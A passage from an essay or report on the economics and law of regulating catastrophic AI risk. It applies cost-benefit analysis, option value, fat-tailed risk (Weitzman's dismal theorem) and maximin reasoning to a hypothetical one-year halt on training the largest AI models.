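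With a risk aversion of 1, she would accept a chance of about 45%. The answers differ so much because at 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit, while at 1.5 well-being has a ceiling, and people in the model are already very close to it today. Growiec and Prettner prefer the stricter answer because most estimates of individuals' risk aversion are above 1.

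How close people are to the ceiling depends on the subsistence level the model assumes, at which well-being is zero. The published results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that level, which would mean an American could subsist on roughly a dollar a year. If the multiple were 50, the same formula would give a tolerable risk of about 9% instead of 0.28%. The finding that only an almost perfectly safe AI is worth building is therefore less robust than Growiec and Prettner suggest.

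In this model, the halt in the example rule can be treated as a one-year delay to the boom. With a risk aversion of 1, the loss from the delay is about 13 times the gain from the extra safety. With a risk aversion of 1.5, the halt is worthwhile with the model's subsistence level but not with a multiple of 50. These results all assume growth of 30% a year, far faster than the world economy has grown at any time on record.

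Giving more weight to future generations can raise the tolerable risk of extinction. With a risk aversion of 1, the tolerable risk rises from 34% at a discount rate of 5% to 88% at 0.2%, because a lower discount rate gives more weight to the centuries of wealth that follow if all goes well.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate what people would pay if nobody could stop AI development. With a risk aversion of 1, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year forever to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Most of what they give up is wealth that the boom has yet to produce, so the figure is a poor guide to what a government could collect in taxes this year.

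In *Accelerating AI* (2010), the American law professor John McGinnis argued that states could not verify a ban on AI research and should support the development of friendly AI instead. He also argued that more capable AI would help societies foresee and control the dangers of other technologies. The verification argument has become weaker for the largest models, because training them takes big data centres full of specialised chips. The effect on other dangers belongs in the calculation, because the costs of a halt would exceed its benefits if a year's delay raised the risk of extinction from other causes by more than about 0.09 percentage points.

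That seems unlikely on the figures Growiec and Prettner use. They estimate that humanity would last a few hundred thousand years or more if only natural disasters threatened it, and that nuclear and biological weapons might shorten this by a factor of ten to a hundred. Dividing 300,000 years by a hundred gives 3,000 years, or a risk of about 0.03% a year. Even an AI that eliminated all of that risk at once would not save enough lives in one year to outweigh the halt. McGinnis's case would also have to rest on other benefits, such as medicine.

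### American guidance on harms without a price

The Office of Management and Budget, which supervises American agencies' cost-benefit analyses for the president, explains the method in Circular A-4. As Robinson recounts, the Biden administration updated the 2003 version in November 2023, and the Trump administration rescinded the update in January 2025. *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025) required the office to reinstate the 2003 text.

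Under the 2003 version, analysts should price an effect if they can, quantify it in other units if they cannot, and otherwise describe it in words. When an important benefit has no price, the circular recommends the break-even calculation, which it calls threshold analysis. The analyst works out the smallest value the unpriced benefit could have for the rule's benefits to still cover its costs, and officials judge whether the real value is likely to be larger. An agency that refused to price extinction could still present the halt this way, by reporting that it costs $850 a person and asking whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving everyone is worth that much.

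The 2023 version took a similar approach but went further in its warnings. According to Febrizio, Hay and Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, it cautioned that net benefits may be an inadequate summary when the analysis does not price some effects. This is good advice for extreme risks, because a table of costs and benefits can otherwise make an unpriced catastrophe appear to cost nothing.

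The two versions differ more in how they value future effects. The 2023 revision set a standard discount rate of 2%, with lower rates for very distant effects. The 2003 version uses 3% and 7%, though analysts may add a calculation at a lower rate when a rule affects future generations. A loss of $1 trillion in 200 years would be worth about $19 billion today at 2%, compared with $2.7 billion at 3%. In April 2025 the budget director also restored the 1992 text of a companion document on the government's own spending programmes, which sets a standard rate of 7% (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). That rate could be a greater obstacle to a long-term research programme on AI safety than to the example rule, because the halt's costs and most of its benefits for living people come soon.

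The 2023 revision also explained when agencies could count effects outside the United States, according to Columbia Law School's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*. Counting those effects makes a large difference for extinction. The benefit of a halt to Americans alone is $10,000 each, which is enough for it to pass a cost-benefit test. If 340 million Americans paid for a halt that protected eight billion people, and every life had the same dollar value, the benefit would be about $235,000 per American.

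Another part of the 2025 order is a more serious obstacle. An agency that proposes a new regulation must identify at least ten existing ones for repeal, and savings from repealed rules must offset the new rule's costs. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* describes this as effectively replacing the benefit-cost test with a comparison of costs and cost savings. The legal scholar Dan Farber makes a related complaint in *Regulatory Blind Spots* (2026), accusing agencies of ignoring key benefits of the rules they are now withdrawing.

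Under the ten-for-one requirement, the halt's benefit of $10,000 a person would not count. In a country of 340 million people, the agency would have to find savings of about $289 billion elsewhere. It could avoid this if a statute required the halt or the budget director granted a waiver. The order also exempts regulations that relate to national security, and an administration that wanted the halt would probably classify it that way.

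## The value of waiting when harm cannot be undone

The calculations so far treat the one-year halt as a single decision. But the government will decide again when the halt ends, and by then it should know more. Two economics papers from 1974 showed that this later decision can change which choice is best today.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a redwood forest that the authorities could keep for recreation or open to clear-cutting. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered public forests in the way of a ring road around Paris. In both cases, cutting the trees is effectively permanent, while keeping them leaves both choices open. An analyst who replaces the forest's uncertain future worth with its average, and ignores what people will learn in the meantime, will recommend cutting too often,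 even if nobody involved minds taking risks.

### A forest in two periods

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, set out the argument with two periods, now and later. People know what each choice brings now but not what it will bring later. In an invented example, logging a forest now brings $10 million immediately and $50 million later. Keeping it brings $5 million from visitors now. There is a 30% chance that researchers will find a valuable plant in the forest, which would make it worth $100 million later if left standing. Otherwise, the standing forest will be worth $10 million. An owner who keeps the forest now can still log it later for the same $50 million.

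| Plan ($ million) | Now | Later, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log now | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Keep forever | 5 | 37 | 42 |
| Keep now, choose later without new information | 5 | 50 | 55 |
| Keep now, choose later once the facts are known | 5 | 65 | 70 |

An owner who will learn nothing should log now, because 60 is more than 55. An owner who will find out about the plant would keep the forest in the lucky 30% of cases and log it in the other 70%, which gives 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 50 = 65. Option value is the amount that learning adds if the owner keeps the forest for now, in this case 70 − 55, or $15 million. In general,

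option value = E[max(K, L)] − max(E[K], E[L]),

where K and L are the later worth of the kept and the logged forest, and E stands for the probability-weighted average. The result is never negative, since an owner with new information can always ignore it. Waiting costs $5 million in immediate income and adds $15 million, so the owner should wait.

Many analyses compare only logging now with keeping the forest forever, which makes logging appear better by $18 million. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that this comparison omits the option to log later, worth $13 million here even without new information (55 − 42), and the value of learning, worth another $15 million. Logging now is right only if its apparent advantage exceeds the sum of these two values. Here the sum is $28 million, so waiting is better.

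Fisher and Hanemann also worked through a partly real case involving a wild relative of corn, found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, that grows back every year and is immune to several major viruses. They assumed a 25% chance that preserving its habitat would lead to cheaper corn. The expected future benefits were $3.1 billion from developing the land and less than $0.8 billion from preserving it. Even so, the option value was $328 million, so developing at once made sense only if its first-period benefits exceeded those of preservation by at least that much.

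Few studies have measured option values for real forests. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD handbook on cost-benefit analysis, describes a study from Costa Rica in which option value justified more conservation. But option value mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation problems, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world.

The 1974 result holds for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to impose a halt. Economists have disputed since 1980 whether it also holds when a decision-maker can choose any amount, as a legislature would if it capped the size of AI models. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that it usually does and that the known exceptions are unlikely to matter much in practice.

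### What a year of testing is worth

In the example rule, training the largest models is like logging the forest, and the halt is like keeping it for now. With a 1% risk of death and a life valued at $10 million, catching every lethal system would be worth $100,000 per person. If testing catches only some of them, the value falls in proportion.

| Share of lethal systems that testing catches | Value of what people learn | Gain after the $850 cost |
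|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | −$850 |
| 0.85% | $850 | $0 |
| 5% | $5,000 | $4,150 |
| 10% | $10,000 | $9,150 |

If the year brings no new information, the halt only postpones the risk, and the $850 is lost. The $10,000 in the bottom row is the benefit that the ordinary cost-benefit analysis already counted, so an analyst must not add it again. The OECD chapter similarly warns that option value is a reminder to make decisions rationally, not a separate part of a forest's value.

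The government may doubt that the tests will work. If they either perform as the example assumes or find nothing, the halt still breaks even when they have an 8.5% chance of working. Someone also has to act on the results. In the forest example, the whole gain comes from cases where the owner changes plans. If developers would build and use a system even after it failed its tests, even accurate tests would be worth nothing.

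The top row of the table slightly understates the value of the halt. Postponing a 1% risk of death by a year gives each person a 1% chance of living a year longer. If 40 more years of life are worth $10 million, that chance is worth about $2,500, which is more than the halt costs. But the halt also postpones the benefits of AI, and benefits of about 2% of GDP a year would cancel the difference. Neither effect comes from learning, so neither is part of the option value.

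### Sunstein's Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) turns this reasoning into a rule for regulators. Under this rule, regulators who lack information about the size or likelihood of an irreversible harm should buy an "option" to prevent it later. He calls this the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle and proposes a separate principle for catastrophes.

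The price of the option is the cost of the precaution, which is $850 a person for the example rule. Judge Posner sees moderate cuts in greenhouse gases as buying such an option, because they keep open the possibility of stopping global warming more cheaply later. Since the option has a price, Sunstein's rule lets a regulator reject a precaution as too expensive, unlike the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle. How much to pay depends on the case.

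In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), Sunstein admits that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in only one direction. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working never gets the afternoon back. If an oil project in Alaska is delayed for five years, the oil does not arrive when it otherwise would have. A loss can also be permanent without justifying special precautions, as when someone loses a wisdom tooth.

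Sunstein thinks environmentalists who speak of irreversible harm mean two different things. Sometimes they mean the loss of future choices, which option value measures, and sometimes they mean the loss of something unique. He calls the second kind of loss incommensurable. People who mourn a species of tiger, for example, don't value it in the way they value money, even if they would pay only a limited sum to save it. Incommensurability rules out treating the tigers as equivalent to a sum of money, but it doesn't determine how much a regulator should spend to save them.

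He thinks option value suits climate change best and uniqueness suits endangered species. Both apply to human extinction. But once there is nothing left to learn, option value falls to zero, and any case for a further halt has to rest on how bad extinction would be and how likely it is.

### Permanent losses on both sides

Precautions can also cause permanent losses. A power company that has built cleaner plants cannot get its money back if global warming turns out to be mild. If it builds nuclear plants instead of burning coal, it may create irreversible dangers. Sunstein concludes that regulators often face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility", and that the right choice depends on how likely and how large the losses on each side are.

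The chance to learn can therefore also be a reason to delay protection. The OECD chapter describes a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. Researchers estimated how much compensation people would want to accept the clean-up immediately rather than take another year to learn what it was worth to them. The estimate was more than 75% of the average amount they would pay for cleaner water.

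The halt in the example rule can cause at least three kinds of permanent loss. The $850 is gone whatever the tests find. If the halt delays a medicine, some patients who would otherwise have lived will die. A country that gives up its lead in AI to a rival may never regain it.

An analyst has to count all of these, but they do not all reduce option value. In the two-period model, a choice today reduces option value only if it takes away a choice tomorrow. After losses of money and even lives during the halt, the government can still allow training again or extend the ban, but extinction would leave nobody to make that choice.

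Losing the lead is different because it can also take away the later choice. If a less careful developer abroad trains the lethal system first, the results of tests at home may no longer matter. As with other causes of extinction, an increase of about 0.09 percentage points in the danger from abroad would cancel the halt's net benefit, and nobody can measure such a small change accurately. The case for a halt in one country therefore depends heavily on what its rivals would do.

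### Slower adoption of AI

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to the spread of AI through an economy. In their model, each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows in advance whether the new technology will lead to a disaster. If it does, every industry using the technology suffers damage, and some cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that there will ever be one.

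An industry should switch as soon as

immediate gain > chance of disaster × chance of being unable to switch back × loss if it cannot.

The chance that disaster strikes at any given moment falls over time, while the new technology's advantage grows. Industries should therefore switch to it gradually, starting with those where it could do the least damage.

Faster progress can be a reason for slower adoption when the possible damage from a technology is larger than what it produces. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. With rapid growth, most of the benefits also lie far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little of the total benefit.

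In one illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen, and an average wait of 20 years if it does. Damage ranges from one to five times an industry's output, and half of the industries using the new technology cannot switch back. The old technology improves by 2% a year. The new one should take about 40 years to reach every industry if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

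These delays are very long partly because the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so early users gain nothing and take on a risk. According to the formula, no industry should switch for roughly the first 18 years in the slower case and the first nine in the faster one. If AI were already much more productive than the alternatives, the first industries should switch sooner. The model also measures damage as lost output, which higher output elsewhere can offset. This measure suits disinformation and cyberattacks better than extinction.

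Without regulation, companies in this model adopt the technology too early if they bear only part of the damage. A government can tax its use, at a higher rate where more of the damage falls on other people. It can also ban the technology in the most dangerous industries until a set date and let other industries decide for themselves. Such a ban resembles the example rule, but it restricts use rather than training and could last for decades.

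### Evidence that comes too late

Waiting is useful in all of these models because people can learn without taking the dangerous step. In the corn example, botanists searched the mountains without having to clear them. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn just as time passes, no matter how few industries use the technology.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, asks what happens if the harms of AI show up only when people use it. Suppose that using AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, that it has a 30% chance of being harmful, and that the harm costs 4 in each period of use. Using it now loses 0.2 on average, since 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2. But widespread use also reveals whether AI is harmful. If it is, people stop, and if it isn't, they gain another 1. The total, without discounting, is

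−0.2 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.5.

If people can stop using AI when it proves harmful, it is better to adopt it quickly, even though the first period brings an expected loss. If they cannot stop, they lose 0.2 on average in each period, or 0.4 in total, and cannot use what they have learned. Gans accepts that irreversibility restores a reason for caution. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends small experiments instead of a pause, to find harms while the damage can still be limited.

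Small experiments are sensible for harms that grow with use, such as job losses or disinformation, but much less reassuring if a single system could kill everyone. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, a disaster that is going to happen has about a 5% chance of happening in the first year. If tests found lethal systems at that rate, the halt would be worth about $4,900 a person. But in their model people learn of the danger from the disaster itself. An economy that survives a disaster in some industries can then keep the technology out of the others, but after an extinction nobody would be left to act on what was learned.

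The evidence therefore has to come from something short of the harm itself, such as a failed safety test, a near miss or a sound theory, and it has to come in time. The example rule relies on tests of existing systems, but the danger may appear only in systems larger than any that exist. Testing might then catch fewer than one lethal system in 118, the rate the halt needs to break even, and people might learn more by training a slightly larger model under close control than by halting completely. The OECD chapter states that people gain nothing by delay if they cannot resolve their ignorance. A permanent ban could still be justified, but only if the danger outweighs the benefits, since waiting would bring no better information.

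### Whether provisional laws do the same work

Lawyers developed similar rules without the mathematics. For example, the European Commission's guidelines of 2000 require precautionary measures to be reviewed. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to describe any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a project would involve, and courts insist that they do so before making those commitments. Sunstein explains this requirement through option value. However, the act only requires officials to consider what they would give up, and they may still go ahead.

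In strict-sense proportionality, the one-year limit matters because it helps keep the burden moderate, while an economist values the year for what people learn during it. If the government imposed the same halt but paid for no tests, the companies would bear the same burden, but the option value would fall from $10,000 a person to zero. A judge could still object at the earlier suitability step, since a halt from which nobody learns anything is hardly suitable for making AI safer.

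It also matters what happens if parliament does nothing when the year ends. The example rule lapses, so training resumes unless somebody acts on the test results. If the halt instead continued until parliament lifted it, delay and disagreement would keep the ban in place. Option value assumes that the decision-maker will use the evidence to make the better choice, and a parliament may fail to do so under either arrangement.

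The two approaches differ most clearly on when a measure should end. Under the Commission's guidelines, it may continue while the data are incomplete and the risk is unacceptable. Under option value, incomplete data justify waiting only if better data are coming and are worth the cost of the wait. Suppose that each further year of testing removes a tenth of the remaining danger and costs another $850 a person. The 24th year would still be worth about $890 a person, but the 25th only about $800, so the halt should end after 24 years. The remaining danger would then be about 0.08%, which a German court might not accept if it read the collider standard literally.

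In practice the share that testing catches would not stay at a tenth, and reviewers would have to estimate it again at each review. This is difficult if the tests find nothing, because either there are no lethal systems or the tests cannot recognise them. Checking only whether experts still worry about AI will not distinguish between the two. It would help to give the testers some systems with dangerous flaws deliberately built in and count how many they find.

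## Deciding when probabilities are unknown

Counting how many planted flaws the testers find would show how well their tests work, but not how likely developers are to build a lethal system by accident, which a cost-benefit analysis also requires. When nobody knows that probability, an analyst can try several values and see whether the conclusion changes. This works badly if the largest losses dominate the total, because people know least about the probabilities of those losses.

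### How an expected loss can grow without limit

Suppose a disaster can come in several sizes, each ten times as costly as the one before. The table compares two cases. In the first, each size is a fifth as likely as the one before, and in the second, it is a twentieth as likely.

| Loss | Chance (a fifth each time) | Expected loss | Chance (a twentieth each time) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
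| $1 billion | 10% | $100 million | 10% | $100 million |
| $10 billion | 2% | $200 million | 0.5% | $50 million |
| $100 billion | 0.4% | $400 million | 0.025% | $25 million |
| $1 trillion | 0.08% | $800 million | 0.00125% | $12.5 million |

In the first world, every row adds twice as much as the one above it. An analyst who stops at $1 trillion gets a total of $1.5 billion, and adding one more row raises it to $3.1 billion. The total has no limit, so the result depends on where the analyst stops. In the second world, the total never exceeds $200 million, however many rows the analyst adds.

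Statisticians say a distribution has a fat tail if the chance of larger outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. With a thin tail, very large losses soon become practically impossible. For instance, if each extra $1 billion of loss halved the chance, a loss of $100 billion would be too unlikely to matter. Both worlds in the table have fat tails, but only the first has an unlimited expected loss.

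In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) compares a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed distribution for global warming this century. Both give roughly a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C. The chance of more than 10°C is 4.1% with the fat tail and 0.67% with the thin one, and the chance of more than 20°C is 1.7% with the fat tail and 0.0045% with the thin one. He knows of no data that could show which distribution is right.

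### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asks how much people should give up today for one extra unit of consumption that is certain to arrive in about two centuries. The poorer the future might be, the more that unit is worth. In his model its price is proportional to

E[C^(−η)],

where C is future consumption as a multiple of today's, η measures risk aversion and E stands for the probability-weighted average. With η = 2, someone who has a tenth of today's consumption values another dollar 100 times as much as people do now.

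His "dismal theorem" rests on three assumptions. First, the value of an extra unit of consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Second, people have to estimate the spread of possible outcomes from a limited number of observations. Third, they have no prior knowledge of a limit on the damage.

The second assumption makes the tail fat. If outcomes follow a bell curve, which has thin tails, but its spread is unknown, the estimate has to average over many bell curves, some narrow and some wide. The wide ones contribute nearly all the extreme outcomes, so the average has a fat tail. More data make the tail thinner, but because extreme events are rare, no finite amount of data rules out the wide curves altogether.

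As the imagined disaster gets larger, its probability falls, but only as a power of its size. The value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially, eventually faster than the probability falls, so its average is infinite. Taken literally, this result means that people should give up almost everything they have to reduce the danger slightly.

Weitzman does not recommend that. He avoids the infinity by setting a floor under consumption, below which people die, and ties the floor to something like the value of a statistical life. If this value, V, is measured in years of consumption and η = 2, the floor is 1/(1 + V) of today's consumption. Strictly stated, the theorem is that for any fixed amount of data, the price of the extra unit grows without limit as V grows.

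Any cap on the loss therefore gives a finite answer, but the answer depends on the cap. If a catastrophe has probability *q*, the share of consumption that people should pay to remove the risk is

qV ÷ (1 + qV).

With V = 1,000 and a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, Weitzman gets about 83%. The rest of the table uses the same model.

| Value of avoiding the catastrophe (V) | Worth paying to remove a 0.5% risk | Worth paying to cut a risk from 1.0% to 0.9% |
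|---|---|---|
| 100 years of consumption | 33% | 9% |
| 1,000 years | 83% | 50% |
| 10,000 years | 98% | 91% |

An ordinary value of a statistical life is somewhere near the first row. Weitzman thinks the value of civilisation, or of life on Earth, is presumably much higher, but nobody has a way to measure it.

The last column applies to the example rule, the one-year halt on training the largest AI models. The halt costs 1% of GDP, so it passes in every row, and it would still pass if V were as low as about ten years. The choice of cap affects how much more than 1% of GDP a government should spend. Depending on the cap, the government could justify a halt that costs 5% of a year's income or half of it.

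Weitzman lists "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen dangers that might compare with extreme climate change, although he thought climate change the most worrying. He compares dangers by how much people know about them. Astronomers have a record of past asteroid impacts. Genetically modified crops have to compete with wild plants that have survived millions of years of mutation, which is some reason to expect that the crops will not take over. By this standard, advanced AI looks more like climate change than like asteroids, because it has no record of earlier cases and no accepted theory limits what could go wrong.

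### The replies of Pindyck and Nordhaus

Pindyck rejects the first assumption. Consumption close to zero usually means death, so an extra dollar at that point should have a very large but finite value, about that of a life, or of many lives if future generations would be lost too.

If this value has a ceiling, a fat tail doesn't always make a precaution worth more. If the value of an extra unit stops rising at 5°C of warming and η = 2, Pindyck's formulas give an average value of 10.4 times today's for the thin-tailed distribution and 7.9 times for the fat-tailed one, because the thin-tailed distribution gives moderate warming a higher probability. If the value stops rising at 15°C instead, the averages are 13.0 and 17.0. This counters the claim that fat tails justify almost any sacrifice, but it also supports Weitzman's other point, because the result still depends on the ceiling.

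Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, shows that assuming an unlimited loss has strange implications. If deflecting a killer asteroid cost $10 trillion, Weitzman's first assumption would imply that people should pay this even if the chance of an impact were one in 10²⁰. In practice, societies tolerate tiny risks of annihilation when prevention is ruinously expensive.

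He also argues that a fat tail is not enough to make the price infinite. In his simplified version, the tail must be very fat or people must be extremely averse to risk. To see how fat the tail might be, he examined falls in output per head over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Declines of more than half occurred in 1.1% of country-years. For a tail like this, he calculates that the theorem would hold only if risk aversion were at least 4, which is above the level economists normally observe.

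This evidence is weaker than it looks. Nordhaus's estimates of the tail vary. With the fattest tail, a risk aversion of about 3.3 would be enough, and that is within the range of 1.5 to 4 that Pindyck reports from the economic literature. National crises are also a poor guide to extinction, because every country in the data had survivors to record its output.

Nordhaus also objects that Weitzman estimated the chance of extreme warming by averaging the upper limits from 22 studies. If the studies are partly independent, combining their evidence should narrow the range. Averaging their upper limits instead gives a study with ten observations the same weight as one with 10,000. People could easily make the same mistake with forecasts of AI catastrophe, although combining those forecasts should narrow the range less, because experts who have all read the same few arguments are hardly independent.

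Nordhaus's most useful point for AI is that the theorem leaves out the effect of policy. If an asteroid is so large that nothing can stop it, the size of the loss doesn't affect what a government should do. Under the example rule, testing misses nine in ten lethal systems, and the halt does nothing to reduce the losses from those. Only catching the other one in ten can justify the rule's cost. An enormous loss is still a strong reason to catch it, but how much a government should spend also depends on how much the rule reduces the risk.

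Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to how he formalised them. Much of the disagreement disappears when only those ideas are considered. Pindyck agrees that if people face a near-existential threat that is not totally improbable, and can do something about it, they should act without waiting for a complicated analysis. But he adds that a society facing several such threats cannot spend as much on each as it would if that threat were the only one. He and Martin later modelled this problem.

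The tail of the loss distribution matters less for extinction than for climate change. If only living people count, the loss cannot exceed the deaths of everyone alive, or $80 quadrillion at $10 million a life. Counting people who might be born later removes this limit. The probability of extinction remains unknown.

### Sunstein's rule for catastrophes

Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) describes unquantifiable probabilities as a major blind spot of American cost-benefit analysis. Decision theorists do not agree on a solution. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* offers one, the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, which becomes stricter as regulators know less. It is separate from his rule for irreversible harms, which relies on option value.

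Sunstein starts with expected value. Where regulators can estimate a probability, they should take a catastrophe's expected cost seriously even if the catastrophe is very unlikely. If the example rule protected all eight billion people, lowering the risk by one in a thousand would save eight million lives on average. The principle needs stating because people often ignore dangers they have never experienced, and politicians have a reason to delay when voters would pay for a precaution now and benefit only in the distant future. So far, Sunstein asks only for a complete cost-benefit analysis.

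He then allows a margin of safety. A family with a $300,000 house and a 1-in-1,000 chance of a fire has an expected loss of $300 a year, but it may sensibly pay $400 for insurance. Regulators can likewise pay somewhat more than the expected loss to avoid a catastrophe. They must still look for the cheapest effective precaution and consider the dangers it creates.

The comparison with insurance fits disasters that people survive. The family pays the extra $100 because money will be worth much more to it after a fire. After an extinction, nobody is left to receive a payment, so this reason for a margin does not apply. A regulator could still add a margin because the estimate may be too low, or because losing everybody is worse than the sum of the individual deaths. Neither reason indicates how large the margin should be. The example rule does not need a margin, since its benefits are almost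 12 times its costs.

For cases where regulators cannot estimate probabilities at all, Sunstein considers maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

### When maximin is reasonable

Maximin leads to absurd choices when probabilities are known. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out that a person who always followed it could never cross a street, because the worst outcome is being killed by a car. He was criticising the philosopher John Rawls, who had used maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what position they would have in it. But Rawls did not recommend the rule for everyday decisions, and described the special conditions under which it makes sense.

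Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, turned those conditions into a version of the precautionary principle in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). Maximin is reasonable when

1. the decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, or good reason to give them little weight;
2. they care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
3. the other options have outcomes that they can hardly accept.

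Gardiner adds that the outcomes must be realistic. Otherwise anyone could defeat a proposal by inventing a disaster, as the German judges feared in the collider case.

Sunstein answers several objections to this argument, including that it is trivial. If people care little about what they give up, they don't need a special principle to tell them to remove a danger, such as when spending $1 could prevent a possible catastrophe. Sunstein accepts this for the easy cases, but he thinks the rule can still guide regulators when the worst outcome is terrible and a precaution is expensive but not ruinous. This weakens Gardiner's second condition and leaves regulators to decide how large a cost is too large.

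Another objection is that maximin requires infinite risk aversion. Sunstein replies that this objection assumes the probabilities are known. A person who refuses to cross the street for fear of an accident gives far too much weight to an outcome she knows is unlikely. Critics cannot accuse a regulator of the same mistake when nobody knows whether the outcome is unlikely.

Some economists, including Milton Friedman, have denied that Knightian uncertainty exists. They argue that anyone who has to bet on an event will accept some odds and reject others, and that those choices reveal a probability. Sunstein replies that people can always name a number, but that this does not make the number a sound basis for policy. Hinton, for example, put the risk from AI at 10% but doubted that anyone could estimate it.

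A regulator who has no information could also treat all outcomes as equally likely. The probabilities then depend on how she lists the outcomes. If they are "AI kills everyone" and "AI does not", the probability of extinction is 50%. If she divides the second outcome into stagnation and prosperity, that probability falls to 33%, although she has learned nothing about AI.

But uncertainty is rarely complete. A panel that cannot agree on a probability may still agree that it lies between 0.2% and 10%. If testing removes a tenth of the danger, the halt's benefits equal its costs at a probability of 0.085%. The halt would therefore pass a cost-benefit test anywhere in the panel's range, and the regulator would not need maximin. She would need another rule only if the range extended below 0.085%.

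Sunstein has since become more explicit about the limits of the rule, and in *Maximin* (2020) he calls it in general "a terrible idea for regulatory policy", because it is likely to leave people worse off. He describes four situations in which it is attractive. In two of them, removing the worst case passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, because that outcome is either fairly likely or bad enough, so maximin leads to the same choice. The other two are fat tails and Knightian uncertainty, where the choice becomes difficult if removing the danger would be very expensive or sacrifice large gains. New technologies can also bring extraordinary benefits, which a regulator who looks only at the worst cases will ignore.

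In his book *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), he is more favourable to maximin, arguing that it may be necessary when officials lack important information and the worst case is too disastrous to contemplate. In a later essay, *‘We simply do not know’*, he mentions that some people believe AI creates an uncertain risk of human extinction. He finds maximin tempting in such cases, but thinks the problems that Knightian uncertainty poses for regulators remain unresolved.

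### Maximin and the example rule

AI seems to meet Gardiner's first condition, since experts' estimates differ widely and nobody can check them. Whether it meets the second depends on the policy measure. People might care little about getting the benefits of AI a year later, but they would care a lot about losing new medicines for good under a permanent ban. The third condition is the main obstacle for the example rule, because the halt itself has an unacceptable outcome.

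| | No lethal system | Lethal system that testing would find | Lethal system that testing would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Lose $850 each | Lose $850 each | Extinction |
| No halt | No loss | Extinction | Extinction |

The worst outcome in both rows is extinction, so maximin gives a regulator no reason to prefer either. Better tests would not change this as long as they could miss a single lethal system. Unless the regulator counts only deaths caused by AI, even a perfect worldwide ban on AI would have the same worst outcome, because a pandemic or an asteroid could still cause extinction.

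A common way to break such a tie is to compare the second-worst outcomes. If the regulator counts every possibility in the table separately, the second-worst outcome is a loss of $850 with the halt and extinction without it, so she chooses the halt. If she lists each different outcome only once, she compares losing $850 with losing nothing, and lets training continue. Her choice depends on how she lists the outcomes, which is also a weakness of treating them all as equally likely.

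She could instead choose whatever makes the worst outcome least likely. This rule clearly favours the halt, and she only has to know that the halt lowers the chance of extinction, not by how much. But the rule sets no limit on cost. She would have to choose the halt even if it cost half of GDP and reduced the danger from 1.0% to 0.99999%, and then look for another measure like it.

Economists sometimes recommend minimising the largest possible regret, a rule that goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. Regret is the difference between what a choice brings and what the best choice would have brought. If the regulator orders the halt, her largest regret is $850 a person. If she does not, her largest regret is a life, or about $10 million a person, if testing would have worked. Under this rule, she should accept almost any halt that costs less than $10 million a person, or about 118 years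 of GDP, which is a limit no government could ever reach.

A usable rule therefore needs a separate limit on spending. Parliament could set a budget for reducing extreme risks and ask regulators to lower the danger as much as possible within it. Or officials could return to the break-even calculation and judge whether a year of testing would lower the danger by more than 0.0085 percentage points. They would not need an exact probability, but they would need to be confident about whether the reduction was above or below that threshold.

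### A duty to regulate AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the lack of reliable probabilities is a reason governments must act. They argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, which would bind states even without a treaty on AI. In their view, the principle now extends beyond environmental law to any scientifically uncertain risk to humanity's existence. Human rights law adds a duty to protect life. They conclude that together these rules oblige states to regulate AI before anyone has proved that it could cause extinction.

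The first step is the most doubtful. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact legal scope. In a 1998 case about hormones in beef, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body declined to decide whether the principle had become a general rule of international law. In 2011 judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making it part of customary law, but did not say that it already was. The duty to protect life is better established, but as the German cases show, courts usually let governments choose how to fulfil it.

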